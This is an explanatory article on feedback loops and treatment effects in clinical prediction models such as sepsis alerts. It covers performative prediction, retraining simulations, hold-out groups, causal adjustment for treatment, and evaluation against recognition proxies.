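A sepsis alert directs treatment to patients with a high predicted risk. If the model underestimates risk, patients go untreated and more of them deteriorate, so the retrained model predicts a higher risk. The ECMO rule instead gives treatment to patients who are predicted to do well. If its forecast is too pessimistic for some patients, they don't receive ECMO, so the new records can't show similar patients surviving with it, which is the only evidence that could correct the forecast.

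Suppose that nobody in this group survives without ECMO, but that better equipment would now let 25% survive with it. A hospital whose first model predicted 9% would never find out, because its recent records would contain no such patient on ECMO, and its retrained model would predict 0%. A hospital whose first model predicted 12% would have kept offering ECMO, seen 25% survive and retrained its model to predict 25%. Each retrained model would lead its hospital to repeat the treatment decisions that made its prediction accurate, so both would look perfectly calibrated. The gap between them would result from a three-point difference in the first forecast.

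### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the general theory of such loops. Their central idea is the map introduced earlier, D(θ), which gives the data that arise when a model with weights θ is in use. Retraining repeats one step:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over records *z* drawn from D(θ_now)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if its performative risk, the average error on the data it produces, is the lowest of any model. The two can differ because retraining treats the current data as fixed, whereas finding an optimal model requires accounting for how the data would change under a different model.

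Their example is a biased coin. An input *x* is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θ*x*. The actual chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where μ is the input's real influence and ε is the prediction's influence. The model's error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows both for *x* = +1, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

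| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once in use | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before any model was in use | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model predicts the correct chance of heads for the coin it helps to bias. The optimal model overstates that chance by more than three percentage points but still has the lowest error, because overstating it biases the coin further, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. A hospital model could likewise reduce its error by exaggerating a poor prognosis, if doctors then withdrew treatment and made the prognosis come true.

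Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions. The error must vary smoothly with the model's weights and curve upwards in every direction, so that it has one clear minimum. A small change in the model must also cause only a small change in the data. An alert threshold can easily break this last condition. If the threshold is 30%, a whole group loses its treatment when its predicted risk moves from 30.1% to 29.9%.

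They also show that stable and optimal models are close to each other under similar conditions, though how close depends on the problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model has the highest performative risk of any. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a model has low performative risk, and even weaker evidence that it is good for patients. Liley and colleagues set a more useful goal, to minimize bad outcomes with a limited amount of treatment, and they give a counterexample in which retraining converges without reaching it.

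Hospitals would find it hard to identify an optimal model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to know how the data would respond to every alternative model. Repeated adjustment is guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk has a simple bowl shape. This is a much stronger assumption than the one needed for stability.

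The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what happened earlier. That is doubtful in a hospital, where staff who have had a year of false alarms probably respond differently from staff who are new to the system. The survey describes extensions of the theory that account for such history.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

Two research groups have estimated how much damage retraining could do by simulating it on real patients' records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a model that predicted death, using 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation assumed that doctors switched to palliative care and the patient died, so it changed the recorded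 outcome to death. The next version of the model was trained on the altered records.

In one experiment, a logistic regression started with a false-alarm rate of 20%. When each updated version was tested on unaltered records, the false-alarm rate kept rising, but AUROC stayed about the same. The updates raised the risk estimates for all patients without much changing how the patients ranked, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

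In a test that followed the records year by year, a model not updated since 1997 did worse than one updated every year if predictions had no effect on outcomes, but better if prediction errors fed back into the records. Updating on the past year alone, which earlier research had recommended as the quickest way to adapt to new data, was one of the worst choices.

These results rest on the extreme assumption that every patient the model wrongly flags will die. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would die regardless of the model, and its first version would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If all 180 died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280, and any intensive-care unit would investigate long before the second update. The researchers describe this as a worst case. When they assumed that doctors followed the model only part of the time, the false-alarm rate rose more slowly.

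In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) kept the worst-case assumption and examined choices that developers control. A threshold chosen to maximise a common accuracy score gave a false-alarm rate of 19%, but a more cautious threshold with a 9% rate gave better average accuracy over the following years. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the false deaths in detail. Without the feedback, the network would eventually have been the better model.

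The best remedy they tested was the crudest, excluding from the later training data every patient the model had flagged. More sophisticated methods, which tried to pick out individual false records, did no better than chance on one of their datasets. But a hospital that excludes all flagged patients has few recent examples of the people it most wants to identify, so it would be slow to notice if their risk had really changed.

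These simulations leave out warnings that prevent the outcome. Akhil Vaid and colleagues included such warnings in a 2023 study using 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated three ways of using models that predict death and acute kidney injury, and ACP Internist reports the resulting losses in performance.

| What the hospital does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Uses the mortality model, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
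| Uses the kidney model, then builds a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The researchers held sensitivity at 90% for the first two rows and varied how often clinicians acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked. For example, a model with a specificity of 70% raises 300 false alarms for every 1,000 patients who survive. Based on the first row, it would raise between about 360 and 570 after one round of retraining. False alarms increase because patients saved when clinicians act on the model's predictions are recorded as survivors, although they looked as ill as those who died. The retrained model is therefore worse at distinguishing survivors from patients who died.

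The second row matters even for a hospital that never retrains a model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a model that prevents sepsis also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so it alters the data for every later model of mortality. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Without such a log, nobody can tell which patient records are safe to train on.

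### Keeping some patients outside the loop

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out group of patients for whom the hospital does not calculate the score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and developers train the next version only on these patients' records. In the earlier example, 40% of the held-out patients would deteriorate every year, so each version would predict 40% and the hospital would go on treating everyone else. A randomly chosen hold-out group can also serve as a trial of whether the score helps.

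The hold-out group doesn't show what would happen without any treatment, because doctors still treat the held-out patients whose illness they recognise. A model trained on this group can therefore still make the asthma mistake. Staff may also learn from the alerts what to look for and apply it to patients who have no score, in which case the model would still have some influence on the hold-out group.

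A hospital choosing how many patients to hold out has to weigh the harm to them against the harm a poorly trained model would do to everyone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients a year, suppose the hospital estimates risk only from the patients it holds out. If that group is small, the estimate could fall below 30% by chance, and the other patients would then lose their treatment for the following year.

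| Patients held out | Extra patients who deteriorate among them | Chance that the estimate falls below 30% | Average extra patients who deteriorate because of that error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 15% | 30 | 35 |
| 50 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.5% | 3 | 23 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.1% | less than 1 | 40 |

Of these four sizes, 50 does the least harm. A real model would need far more patients because it has many inputs and usually predicts a rarer outcome. At the sepsis rate Kamran and colleagues found in Michigan, 2,000 held-out stays would include only about 100 cases.

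The ethical objection is that held-out patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. In the second row, ten people deteriorate so that later patients can have a better model. If a sepsis alert saves one life per 300 patients with sepsis, the estimate used earlier, then holding out about 6,000 hospital stays would lead to one more death. The objection is weak while nobody knows whether a score helps, as is still true of many sepsis models. It becomes much stronger once a trial has found fewer deaths, as the CONCERN trial did.

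A hospital could keep a hold-out group only for a short period before each planned update, so that fewer patients are treated without the model. Its records from before the model went live can also serve as a hold-out group, but they become less useful as patients and treatments change.

### What real hospital data have shown

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such feedback loops as "not yet observed in healthcare", although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. Later work by Adam, Liley, Vaid and their colleagues shows what could happen, but none of it followed a hospital that retrained a live model. The two sets of simulations used data from real patients, but the researchers set the rules for who received treatment and whether it worked. The size of the loss in practice is still unknown.

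Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites a non-medical example, an analysis finding that price estimates on Zillow, an American property website, amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high.

Hospitals have provided evidence for separate parts of the loop. Doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis, and staff in Bern ordered more laboratory tests after an alert. Some hospitals have probably also trained a model on records that an earlier model had influenced. Four health systems tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. If they tuned it on records from when staff received version 1's alerts, version 2 learned partly from care that version 1 had prompted. Version 1 probably prevented few cases of sepsis, but its alerts may have increased the number recorded.

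A hospital would struggle to measure such effects from its ordinary records. If accuracy changes after an update, the cause may be the old model's influence or an unrelated change in patients or practice, and Liley and colleagues note that these are hard to tell apart. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. They estimate the number of patients needed in each group as

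*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

where *s* is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. To detect a fall in risk from 40% to 20%, each group would need about 40 patients. If an alert lowered deaths among patients with sepsis from 10% to 9.7%, each group would need about 76,000, and even then the test would detect the effect only about half the time. At the rate at which the Michigan hospital recorded sepsis, it would take roughly a century to see that many patients.

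## Can a model be trained to predict the condition and not the response to it?

Developers can try to keep clinicians' behaviour out of a model in four main ways. They can restrict its inputs, end the training records at the first sign that clinicians have recognised the condition, change the label, or adjust statistically for treatment. Each method has a drawback, and none removes all the influence of suspicion and treatment from the data.

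### Inputs recorded for nearly every patient

Prasad and colleagues, who described the awareness deadlock, built triage models that need no test results. They randomly selected 750 patients seen at one Boston emergency department in 2014–16 who had at least one sign of possible serious illness, such as low blood pressure or admission to intensive care. A random sample contains few cases of sepsis, so they added patients who met Medicare's criteria for it. They trained the models on 1,164 patients and held back 499 for testing. Another 784 patients came from four hospitals in 2016–18.

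The simplest model was a logistic regression on age, sex and the first set of vital signs. A second version added whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes/no questions:

- Did the patient report fatigue or have an altered mental state?
- Had anyone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
- Did the patient have both a local symptom, such as flank pain, and a general one, such as fever?

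| Model | AUROC, hold-out test | AUROC, four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 0.63 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Age, sex and first vital signs | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
| With the three questions and chronic illness | 0.83 | 0.78–0.83 |
| 24 inputs from everything known at triage | 0.82 | not tested |

The version with 24 inputs did no better than the one with three questions, so there may be little more to extract from triage data, at least with logistic regression. Prasad and colleagues call the simplest model's performance "middling" and expect it to produce frequent false alarms, missed cases or both.

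At a threshold meant for screening, the version with questions had an average sensitivity of 79%, specificity of 67% and positive predictive value of 52% at the four hospitals. But about a third of the patients there had sepsis, because the researchers had added likely cases to the sample. Only 16 of the roughly 400 patients they drew at random had it. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 9%.

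The three questions also bring some suspicion back into the model's inputs. One asks whether somebody working outside the department was worried about infection. Chart reviewers took the answers from the triage note and the emergency clinician's first history, and a clinician who suspects an infection asks more about fever. Busy triage staff might answer less carefully than the reviewers did, so Prasad and colleagues suggest asking the questions only when the simplest model gives a raised score. Their label was the CDC rule, which requires a blood culture and antibiotics, so even a model whose inputs were unaffected by suspicion would have been trained to find the patients whom doctors recognised.

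They think a vital-signs model may be most useful for prompting a lactate test or a second set of vital signs. This seems right, because a false alarm then leads to a blood test instead of a course of antibiotics. A correct alarm gets the test done, and without that result, a model that also uses lab results would have kept the patient's score low.

Restricting a model to vital signs works best at triage, where almost everyone has one set taken. On a ward, nurses check patients more often when they are worried, and this can affect a model's predictions even if the number of checks is not an input. Suppose the model uses the highest heart rate in the past 12 hours, and every patient's readings each have an independent 10% chance of exceeding 110. A patient checked every four hours then has a 27% chance of at least one reading above 110, while a patient checked every hour has a 72% chance.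 Developers could reduce this effect by using only readings from fixed times, but they would lose the extra readings for the patients most likely to be deteriorating.

Lasko and colleagues warn that removing every input shaped by local practice could be disastrous for accuracy, because nearly everything in a record is shaped that way. They propose keeping all the inputs but dividing the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would use the whole record to estimate the patient's underlying condition. A disease model, shared between hospitals, would make its prediction from that estimate alone.

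Their closest example is a system for reading eye scans. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. The developers had already split the system into one part that mapped the layers of the retina and another that recommended referrals. Retraining only the first part cut the error rate on the new scanner to 3%. This worked because people could label the layers by looking at a scan, but nobody can label the true state of an untested patient's organs in the same way.

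### Training only on the hours before the first order

Developers can also keep all the inputs but end each training record just before the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic. This excludes the order, the results that follow and the treatment. Ending the record at the onset of sepsis is not strict enough because, as Lasko and colleagues point out, the fever and fast heart rate just before onset may come from a period when the illness was already obvious.

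The records of patients without sepsis need a comparable end point. If they run until discharge, the model can tell the two groups apart by the length of the record or by events shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator. Many of these patients never have an order, so developers have to choose an end point, for example by matching each patient to a septic patient and ending both records the same number of hours after arrival.

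This remedy does little for missed cases. In the earlier ward of 1,000 patients, doctors missed sepsis in ten. Those ten have no order, so their records stay whole, but they still count as healthy under a label such as Sepsis-3. The model learns to predict which patients doctors are about to suspect. That could lead to earlier care for the 40 recognised patients, but training would still lower the scores of the ten who were missed.

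When doctors recognise sepsis quickly, the training record loses most of the patient's data. If a doctor orders cultures ten minutes after a patient arrives, the record may hold one set of vital signs or nothing, and developers may have to drop the patient. Training on the slower, less obvious cases that remain may improve early warning, but the model will underestimate how common sepsis is among new arrivals.

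Ending the record at the first order also doesn't help with patients whose early antibiotics prevented organ failure. It removes the treatment from the inputs, but the treatment still affects the outcome, so these patients are still labeled as never having had sepsis.

### Labels that depend less on orders

Expert review is the most direct way to separate the label from the judgement of the patient's own doctor. A panel can read each chart and decide whether the patient had sepsis, or when its members would have started treatment, as Weissman and colleagues suggested. This takes a lot of labour. To answer their questions about symptoms, Prasad and colleagues had two trained reviewers read each patient's notes and a third settle disagreements. They limited their later sample to 800 because of the staff available. Epic, by comparison, developed version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000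 encounters.

Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, address the problem seen in the pneumonia example, in which effective treatment makes high-risk patients look safe. They call this treatment-related censoring, a term they credit to a 2013 paper by Paxton and colleagues. They ask clinicians to compare two moments and say which was worse, because clinicians can often do this even when they find it hard to put a number on how sick a patient is. A patient whose blood pressure has collapsed is sicker than she was the day before, whether or not treatment later saves her.

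Training turns these comparisons into a severity score *g*(*x*), where *x* is the set of measurements at one moment. If clinicians judge moment *i* to be worse than moment *j*, the linear version of the method asks for

*g*(*x*ᵢ) − *g*(*x*ⱼ) ≥ 1

and adds a penalty for any shortfall. A second penalty discourages sudden jumps between consecutive readings, because sepsis usually develops gradually:

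[(*g*(*x*ₙ₊₁) − *g*(*x*ₙ)) / (*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ)]²

On intensive-care records, Dyagilev and Saria found that their scores ranked severity and detected later adverse events better than established clinical scores. In simulations where treatment patterns changed, their scores were also more robust than those from other approaches. But a severity score is not a probability, so a hospital can't check its calibration or use it to weigh the risks of treatment. The comparisons used for training can also depend on clinicians' behaviour. The researchers generated some of them automatically from guideline rules for the stages of sepsis, which require results from tests that clinicians chose to order.

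Another option is to count the treatment as part of the outcome. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, call this the composite strategy. In their example, the label for a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, included needing a ventilator, a transfusion or dialysis. This makes sense when patients rarely get the treatment unless they are about to have the event. Doctors start antibiotics on much weaker grounds, so a composite label for sepsis would count many precautionary prescriptions as cases and train the model to predict when doctors prescribe.

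Death and organ failure can occur whether or not anyone suspects an infection, but they depend on the care the patient received. Removing that influence requires deciding what care to assume when making the prediction.

### Four answers to one question about risk

van Geloven and colleagues show how much the choice matters with data on 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis. The event was death, and the treatment was a kidney transplant, which 749 of them received. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the researchers obtained these ten-year risks:

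| Question | Risk |
|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody receives a transplant? | 59–62% |
| How likely is death if doctors allocate transplants as they do now? | 43% |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% |
| How likely is either death or a transplant? | 95% |

A patient told only that "the risk is 43%" could reasonably think the figure applies to life on dialysis. The researchers cite a review of 16 published models of death on dialysis. For five of the models, follow-up ended at transplantation with no explanation of how this affected the prediction, and for another five there was no description of how transplants were handled.

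Only the first figure can help a doctor decide whether to treat. The other three depend on future doctors treating patients as past doctors did, which stops being true once the prediction influences treatment.

Developers can make an ordinary risk score safer by showing what treatment it assumes. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting the patient's likely treatment alongside the risk. In the pneumonia example, a doctor would see a 6% risk of death next to a 90% chance of intensive care, and would be much less likely to send the patient home. This method needs no new assumptions, but the doctor still has to guess what the risk would be without intensive care.

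Prediction under intervention is meant to estimate that risk directly. The model gives the expected outcome under a stated treatment, or under several for comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues add that doctors using ordinary models are tempted to assume a fixed relationship between risk and benefit. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, but another patient with the same risk may benefit from it.

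Researchers disagree about how many models need causal methods. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute an article's conclusion that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful. They call it overstated because a clinical prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, not to show that changing an input would change that outcome. They are right about models used to plan staffing or tell patients what usually happens. Balcarcel and colleagues also accept that risk estimation alone may not require causal methods. A sepsis alert is harder to defend on these grounds because its purpose is to change treatment.

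### Treatment that begins after the prediction

A model trained on patients who are untreated at the time of prediction may not predict the untreated risk, because many of them start treatment before the outcome. Statisticians call this treatment drop-in. Excluding these patients biases the sample, because those who stay untreated to the end tend to be those who stayed well.

Censoring at treatment is a partial solution. The developer follows each patient until treatment starts and ignores what happens afterwards. This gives the right answer if the decision to treat depended only on information the model had when it made the prediction, but doctors also respond to what happens after the prediction.

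Suppose 200 patients look the same on arrival. Two hours later, 100 have worsened and 100 are stable. Without treatment, 40% of the worsening patients and 10% of the stable ones would go into shock, so the untreated risk for all 200 is 25%. Doctors treat 80 of the worsening patients and 20 of the stable ones, and treatment halves the risk.

A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk of shock at 16.5%, because 33 of the 200 patients go into shock. Censoring the treated patients at two hours leaves 100 patients, of whom 16 go into shock, a risk of 16%. Both estimates are far below 25%. The censored estimate is low because only 20 of the remaining 100 patients became worse.

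Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance. Each untreated patient gets a weight of one divided by the probability of going untreated, given how the patient was doing.

| | Became worse | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Left untreated | 20 | 80 |
| Shock among the untreated | 8 | 8 |
| Probability of going untreated | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 5 | 1.25 |
| Weighted patients | 100 | 100 |
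| Weighted cases of shock | 40 | 10 |

Each untreated patient who became worse now counts as five. The weighted data contain 50 cases among 200 patients, which gives the correct risk of 25%.

In real records, treatment can start at any hour, so the probabilities multiply. A patient with an 80% chance of going untreated in each of three hours has a 51% chance of going untreated throughout, and a weight of about 2. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, use a stabilised version of the weight:

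weight = product over steps *k* of P(*A*ₖ | earlier treatment, *X*₀) / P(*A*ₖ | earlier treatment, *X*₀, …, *X*ₖ)

Here *A*ₖ is the treatment at step *k*, *X*₀ is the model's input at the time of prediction, and *X*₁ to *X*ₖ are the later measurements. The top line keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. In the example, it changes them from 5 and 1.25 to 2.5 and 0.625, and the risk is still 25%.

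A marginal structural model is fitted to data weighted in this way, with *X*₀ and the treatment history as inputs. To predict the untreated risk for a new patient, the developer sets every treatment to zero. The later measurements can't be ordinary inputs because they don't exist yet at the time of the prediction. Treatment also acts partly through them, as when a statin lowers cholesterol, so adjusting for them would hide some of its benefit.

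Sperrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two time points. In one setting, where patients would be treated if their predicted risk exceeded 40%, the marginal structural model selected 29.2% of patients for treatment. A model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%, and one trained on patients who were untreated at the start selected 14.9%.

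The difference was much smaller in real data. Among nearly three million patients in English general practice, 5.7% started a statin during follow-up. With a 10% threshold for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, 26.2% of the patients would have qualified for statins under the marginal structural model and 22.6% under the ordinary model, a difference of about 107,000 people.

The weighted model estimated that statins lowered the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%, a smaller reduction than trials generally find. Doctors may have given statins to people at higher risk for reasons the data did not capture. Many patients may also have stopped taking them, which the analysis did not model. Either would make the model underestimate the benefit of statins, and so probably also patients' risk without them.

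Developers can instead adjust the model using the size of the treatment effect in randomised trials. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) call this approach pragmatic and promising. The approach avoids estimating the effect from records in which sicker patients got more treatment, but it assumes that the effect in the trials also applies to the model's patients. For sepsis, the best-known estimates of the harm from delaying antibiotics come from studies that did not randomise the delay, so developers have no comparable trial result to use.

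### When the assumptions fail

The record doesn't directly show the untreated risk, so every method for estimating it relies on assumptions. Van Geloven and colleagues set out three. The first is no unmeasured confounding, meaning the data include everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. The second, positivity, is that every kind of patient is sometimes treated and sometimes not. The third, consistency, is that an untreated patient in the record has the same outcome as that patient would have had if the treatment were unavailable.

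In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) measured what happens when such assumptions fail. They simulated patients over 24 hours in hospital and compared two versions of a Gaussian process, which fits smooth curves to measurements taken at irregular times. One version predicted each patient's course under whatever treatment usually followed. The other modelled the effect of treatment and predicted the course without further treatment. The researchers trained both on data from three treatment policies and tested them on the same patients. Policies A and B met the second version's assumptions, but policy C did not.

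| Policy in the training data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, treatment modelled | Average change in score from policy A, ordinary | Average change in score from policy A, treatment modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 | – | – |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.162 | 0.128 |

Switching from policy A to policy B moved the ordinary model's score for the same patient by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other version's score barely changed. Under policy C, the other version still had the higher AUROC, but its scores became almost as unstable as the ordinary model's, and its ranking of patients shifted even more.

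A developer can't tell from the data which of these situations applies. Schulam and Saria acknowledge that the assumptions generally can't be tested. Agreement between methods doesn't test them either. The dialysis estimates of 59% to 62% came from four analyses, but two used only age and type of dialysis, and the other two added only other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If transplant teams also considered something else, such as frailty, all four could be wrong in the same direction.

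Urgent care makes unmeasured confounding likely, because doctors decide within minutes and often respond to things they record later or not at all. Suppose the only sign of getting worse in the example of 200 patients was mottled skin that nobody wrote down. All 200 patients would then look identical in the data, and because half were untreated, the software would give every untreated patient a weight of 2. The estimated risk would stay at 16%.

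Positivity is also hard to satisfy, because guidelines recommend treating septic shock immediately. If doctors treated all 100 of the patients who became worse, the record would not show how such patients fare without treatment. If they treated 99, the one untreated patient would get a weight of 100, and the estimated risk for the whole group would be 55% if that patient went into shock and 5% if not. That patient would probably also be unusual, for example someone receiving only comfort care.

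The timing of measurements is another problem for sepsis models. Schulam and Saria's method assumes that the timing of a measurement reveals nothing about the patient's condition beyond what the record already shows. This is doubtful, because a doctor who orders a blood test at 4 am may be responding to something that isn't in the record. Sperrin and colleagues also say that their approach doesn't yet account for sicker patients being measured more often. A method that corrects for treatment can therefore still use inputs that depend on what doctors suspect.

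The usual sepsis labels don't suit these methods either. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, counts a patient as a case only if staff gave antibiotics, so everyone's risk of Sepsis-3 without antibiotics is zero by definition. A developer who wants to predict what happens without treatment needs another label, such as organ failure or death.

A doctor usually has to choose between treating now and waiting for more results, so the risk if a patient never receives antibiotics is also of little use. A model could compare those two options over the next few hours. Van Geloven and colleagues note that a shorter prediction period can make positivity easier to satisfy, and records contain many patients with possible sepsis but no shock, some of whom doctors treated immediately and some of whom they did not. The doctors' reasons would still matter, and many would be missing from the record.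 Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend these methods only where developers have large, good-quality randomised trials with detailed patient data, or records in which they can plausibly assume that nothing important is missing.

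## How should a model be judged before and after it goes into use?

Developers make several different claims for clinical risk models, and a test that supports one claim may say nothing about another. Yang and colleagues, who separated the four problems that people call leakage, propose matching the evidence to the claim. Applied to a sepsis alert, the idea looks like this:

| Claim | Test that can support it | What the test leaves open |
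|---|---|---|
| The model predicts who will have sepsis on their record | Score it on past patients, using only data visible at the time | Whether doctors already knew |
| It predicts sepsis before doctors act | Count only scores from before a recognition proxy | Whether doctors suspected sepsis but had not yet acted |
| It detects a decline already visible in the chart, before doctors act | Compare its alerts with experts' judgements of the chart at each moment | Whether an earlier warning helps |
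| It works on this hospital's live data | Run it silently | How staff would respond |
| It helps patients | Compare similar patients with and without alerts | Whether the benefit would carry over to other hospitals |

### Choosing a recognition proxy

The result of testing whether a model predicts sepsis before doctors act depends on what the evaluator treats as a sign that doctors have recognized it. Yang and colleagues compare the possible signs. A written suspicion, such as "possible infection" in a ward note, is closest to what the doctor was thinking, but doctors often write notes late or not at all. Test orders have clearer timestamps but may be routine. Treatment orders are well defined but usually come later, and diagnostic codes can lag by days.

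A hypothetical woman returns to a ward after bowel surgery. The hospital measures lactate in all such patients. The model alerts at 14:30.

| Possible proxy | Time | When the alert came |
|---|---|---|
| Routine lactate order | 08:00 | 6.5 hours after |
| Nurse's note that she looks unwell | 15:10 | 40 minutes before |
| Blood culture order | 16:00 | 1.5 hours before |
| Antibiotic order | 17:00 | 2.5 hours before |
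| Sepsis criteria met | 19:30 | 5 hours before |

The same alert is hours late or hours early depending on which row it is timed against. The lactate order is clearly the wrong choice, because nobody suspected anything at 08:00. But a rule that stops at the first lactate, culture or antibiotic order would stop there, and a database may not show whether an order came from a protocol or a worried doctor.

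Routine orders can change a model's measured sensitivity across a whole hospital, even when the model and the doctors behave as before. Suppose a model alerts two hours after arrival for 50 of 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors order cultures an hour later. If only alerts before the culture order count, its sensitivity is 50%. Now suppose a protocol also requires a lactate test, ordered on arrival, for 60% of the patients the model will flag and 60% of those it won't. If alerts must come before the first order of either kind, only 20 count, and sensitivity drops to 20%.

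Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to state how they handle routine orders, missing timestamps and patients with no proxy, and to repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. The choice of proxy mattered for version 1 of Epic's model, which looked better when researchers stopped the analysis at fluid orders than at culture orders. If a model does well under every reasonable proxy, that is fairly good evidence that it gives early warning. It still doesn't prove that the model came before the doctor's suspicion, because records don't show when that suspicion began.

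### Judging the chart as it stood at the time

A model can pass this test by predicting sepsis that has not begun. A developer may instead claim that the model detects patients who are already getting worse before the staff do, but accurate prediction of later events can't establish this. Suppose that 30% of one group of patients and 70% of another later have sepsis on their record. If sepsis will be recorded for every patient who is now getting worse and for nobody else, then 30% and 70% are getting worse now. But if it will be recorded for 80% of the patients who are getting worse and 20% of the others, the same data mean that 17% and 83% are getting worse now.

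Yang and colleagues therefore propose a separate reference, which they call an "as-of" reference. Experts, or a rule that researchers have validated, judge whether the chart already shows a meaningful departure from the expected course, using only what was visible at that time. They don't see the model's output, the later care or the outcome. The framework has three tests:

1. **Is the reference sound?** Researchers set the criteria beforehand, mix the charts of patients who later had the outcome with charts of those who didn't, and report how often reviewers agree. To prevent hindsight, they reveal each chart in stages and lock earlier answers, or give different moments from one patient's stay to different reviewers.
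2. **Does the model match the reference?** Researchers measure discrimination, calibration and the number of false alerts per patient-day. Patients who got worse and recovered without treatment still count as having got worse.
3. **Does the alert come before recognition?** Among patients whom staff later recognised, researchers compare the time of the first alert with the recognition proxy and with the reviewers' judgements.

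For the woman after bowel surgery, suppose reviewers judge her chart every two hours. At 12:00 they see an ordinary recovery. At 14:00 they see a rising heart rate and new confusion, and judge that she is getting worse. Her decline therefore became recognisable at some point after 12:00 and no later than 14:00. With the culture order at 16:00 as the proxy, an alert could fall into any of four periods:

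| Time of first alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Up to 12:00 | A prediction, made before the chart showed a decline |
| After 12:00, up to 14:00 | Uncertain, because the reviewers can't date the change more exactly |
| After 14:00, before 16:00 | The model detected a visible decline before the doctor acted |
| From 16:00 | The doctor had already acted |

The alert at 14:30 falls in the third row. It came an hour and a half before the culture order, and the decline had been recognisable for at least two hours by the time of that order. A conventional study would credit the model with five hours of warning, measured to the sepsis criteria at 19:30. Yang and colleagues split that figure in two:

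time from alert to recorded event = time from alert to recognition + time from recognition to recorded event

For this patient, 3.5 of the 5 hours of apparent warning came after the doctor had ordered a culture.

The reference's main advantage over labels such as Sepsis-3 is that it doesn't require anyone to have suspected an infection. If doctors overlook a patient whose chart shows she is getting worse, the second test counts her as a case, and a model that flags her gets credit. The third test leaves her out because she has no recognition time to compare with the alert.

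The proposed framework has not yet been tried on data. Its developers support it with proofs and constructed examples, so it is unknown how well reviewers would agree on real charts. Even if they agreed, they could be wrong, because they can only judge what staff recorded. A patient whom nobody examined may look well to them too. Reviewers could also infer from hourly blood pressures that a nurse was worried, even if the chart contains no orders.

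Expert review would also take a lot of time. Suppose three reviewers each assess 500 stays of 48 hours, making one judgement for every two hours of a stay and spending five minutes on each. They would make 36,000 judgements, which would take 3,000 hours. Yang and colleagues suggest one main review, with a second reviewer independently repeating a sample. If the second reviewer repeated a fifth of the judgements, the work would fall to 1,200 hours. But at the Michigan rate, only about 25 of 500 randomly chosen stays would involve sepsis, so researchers would have to add likely cases and then weight the results to reflect the ordinary mix of patients.

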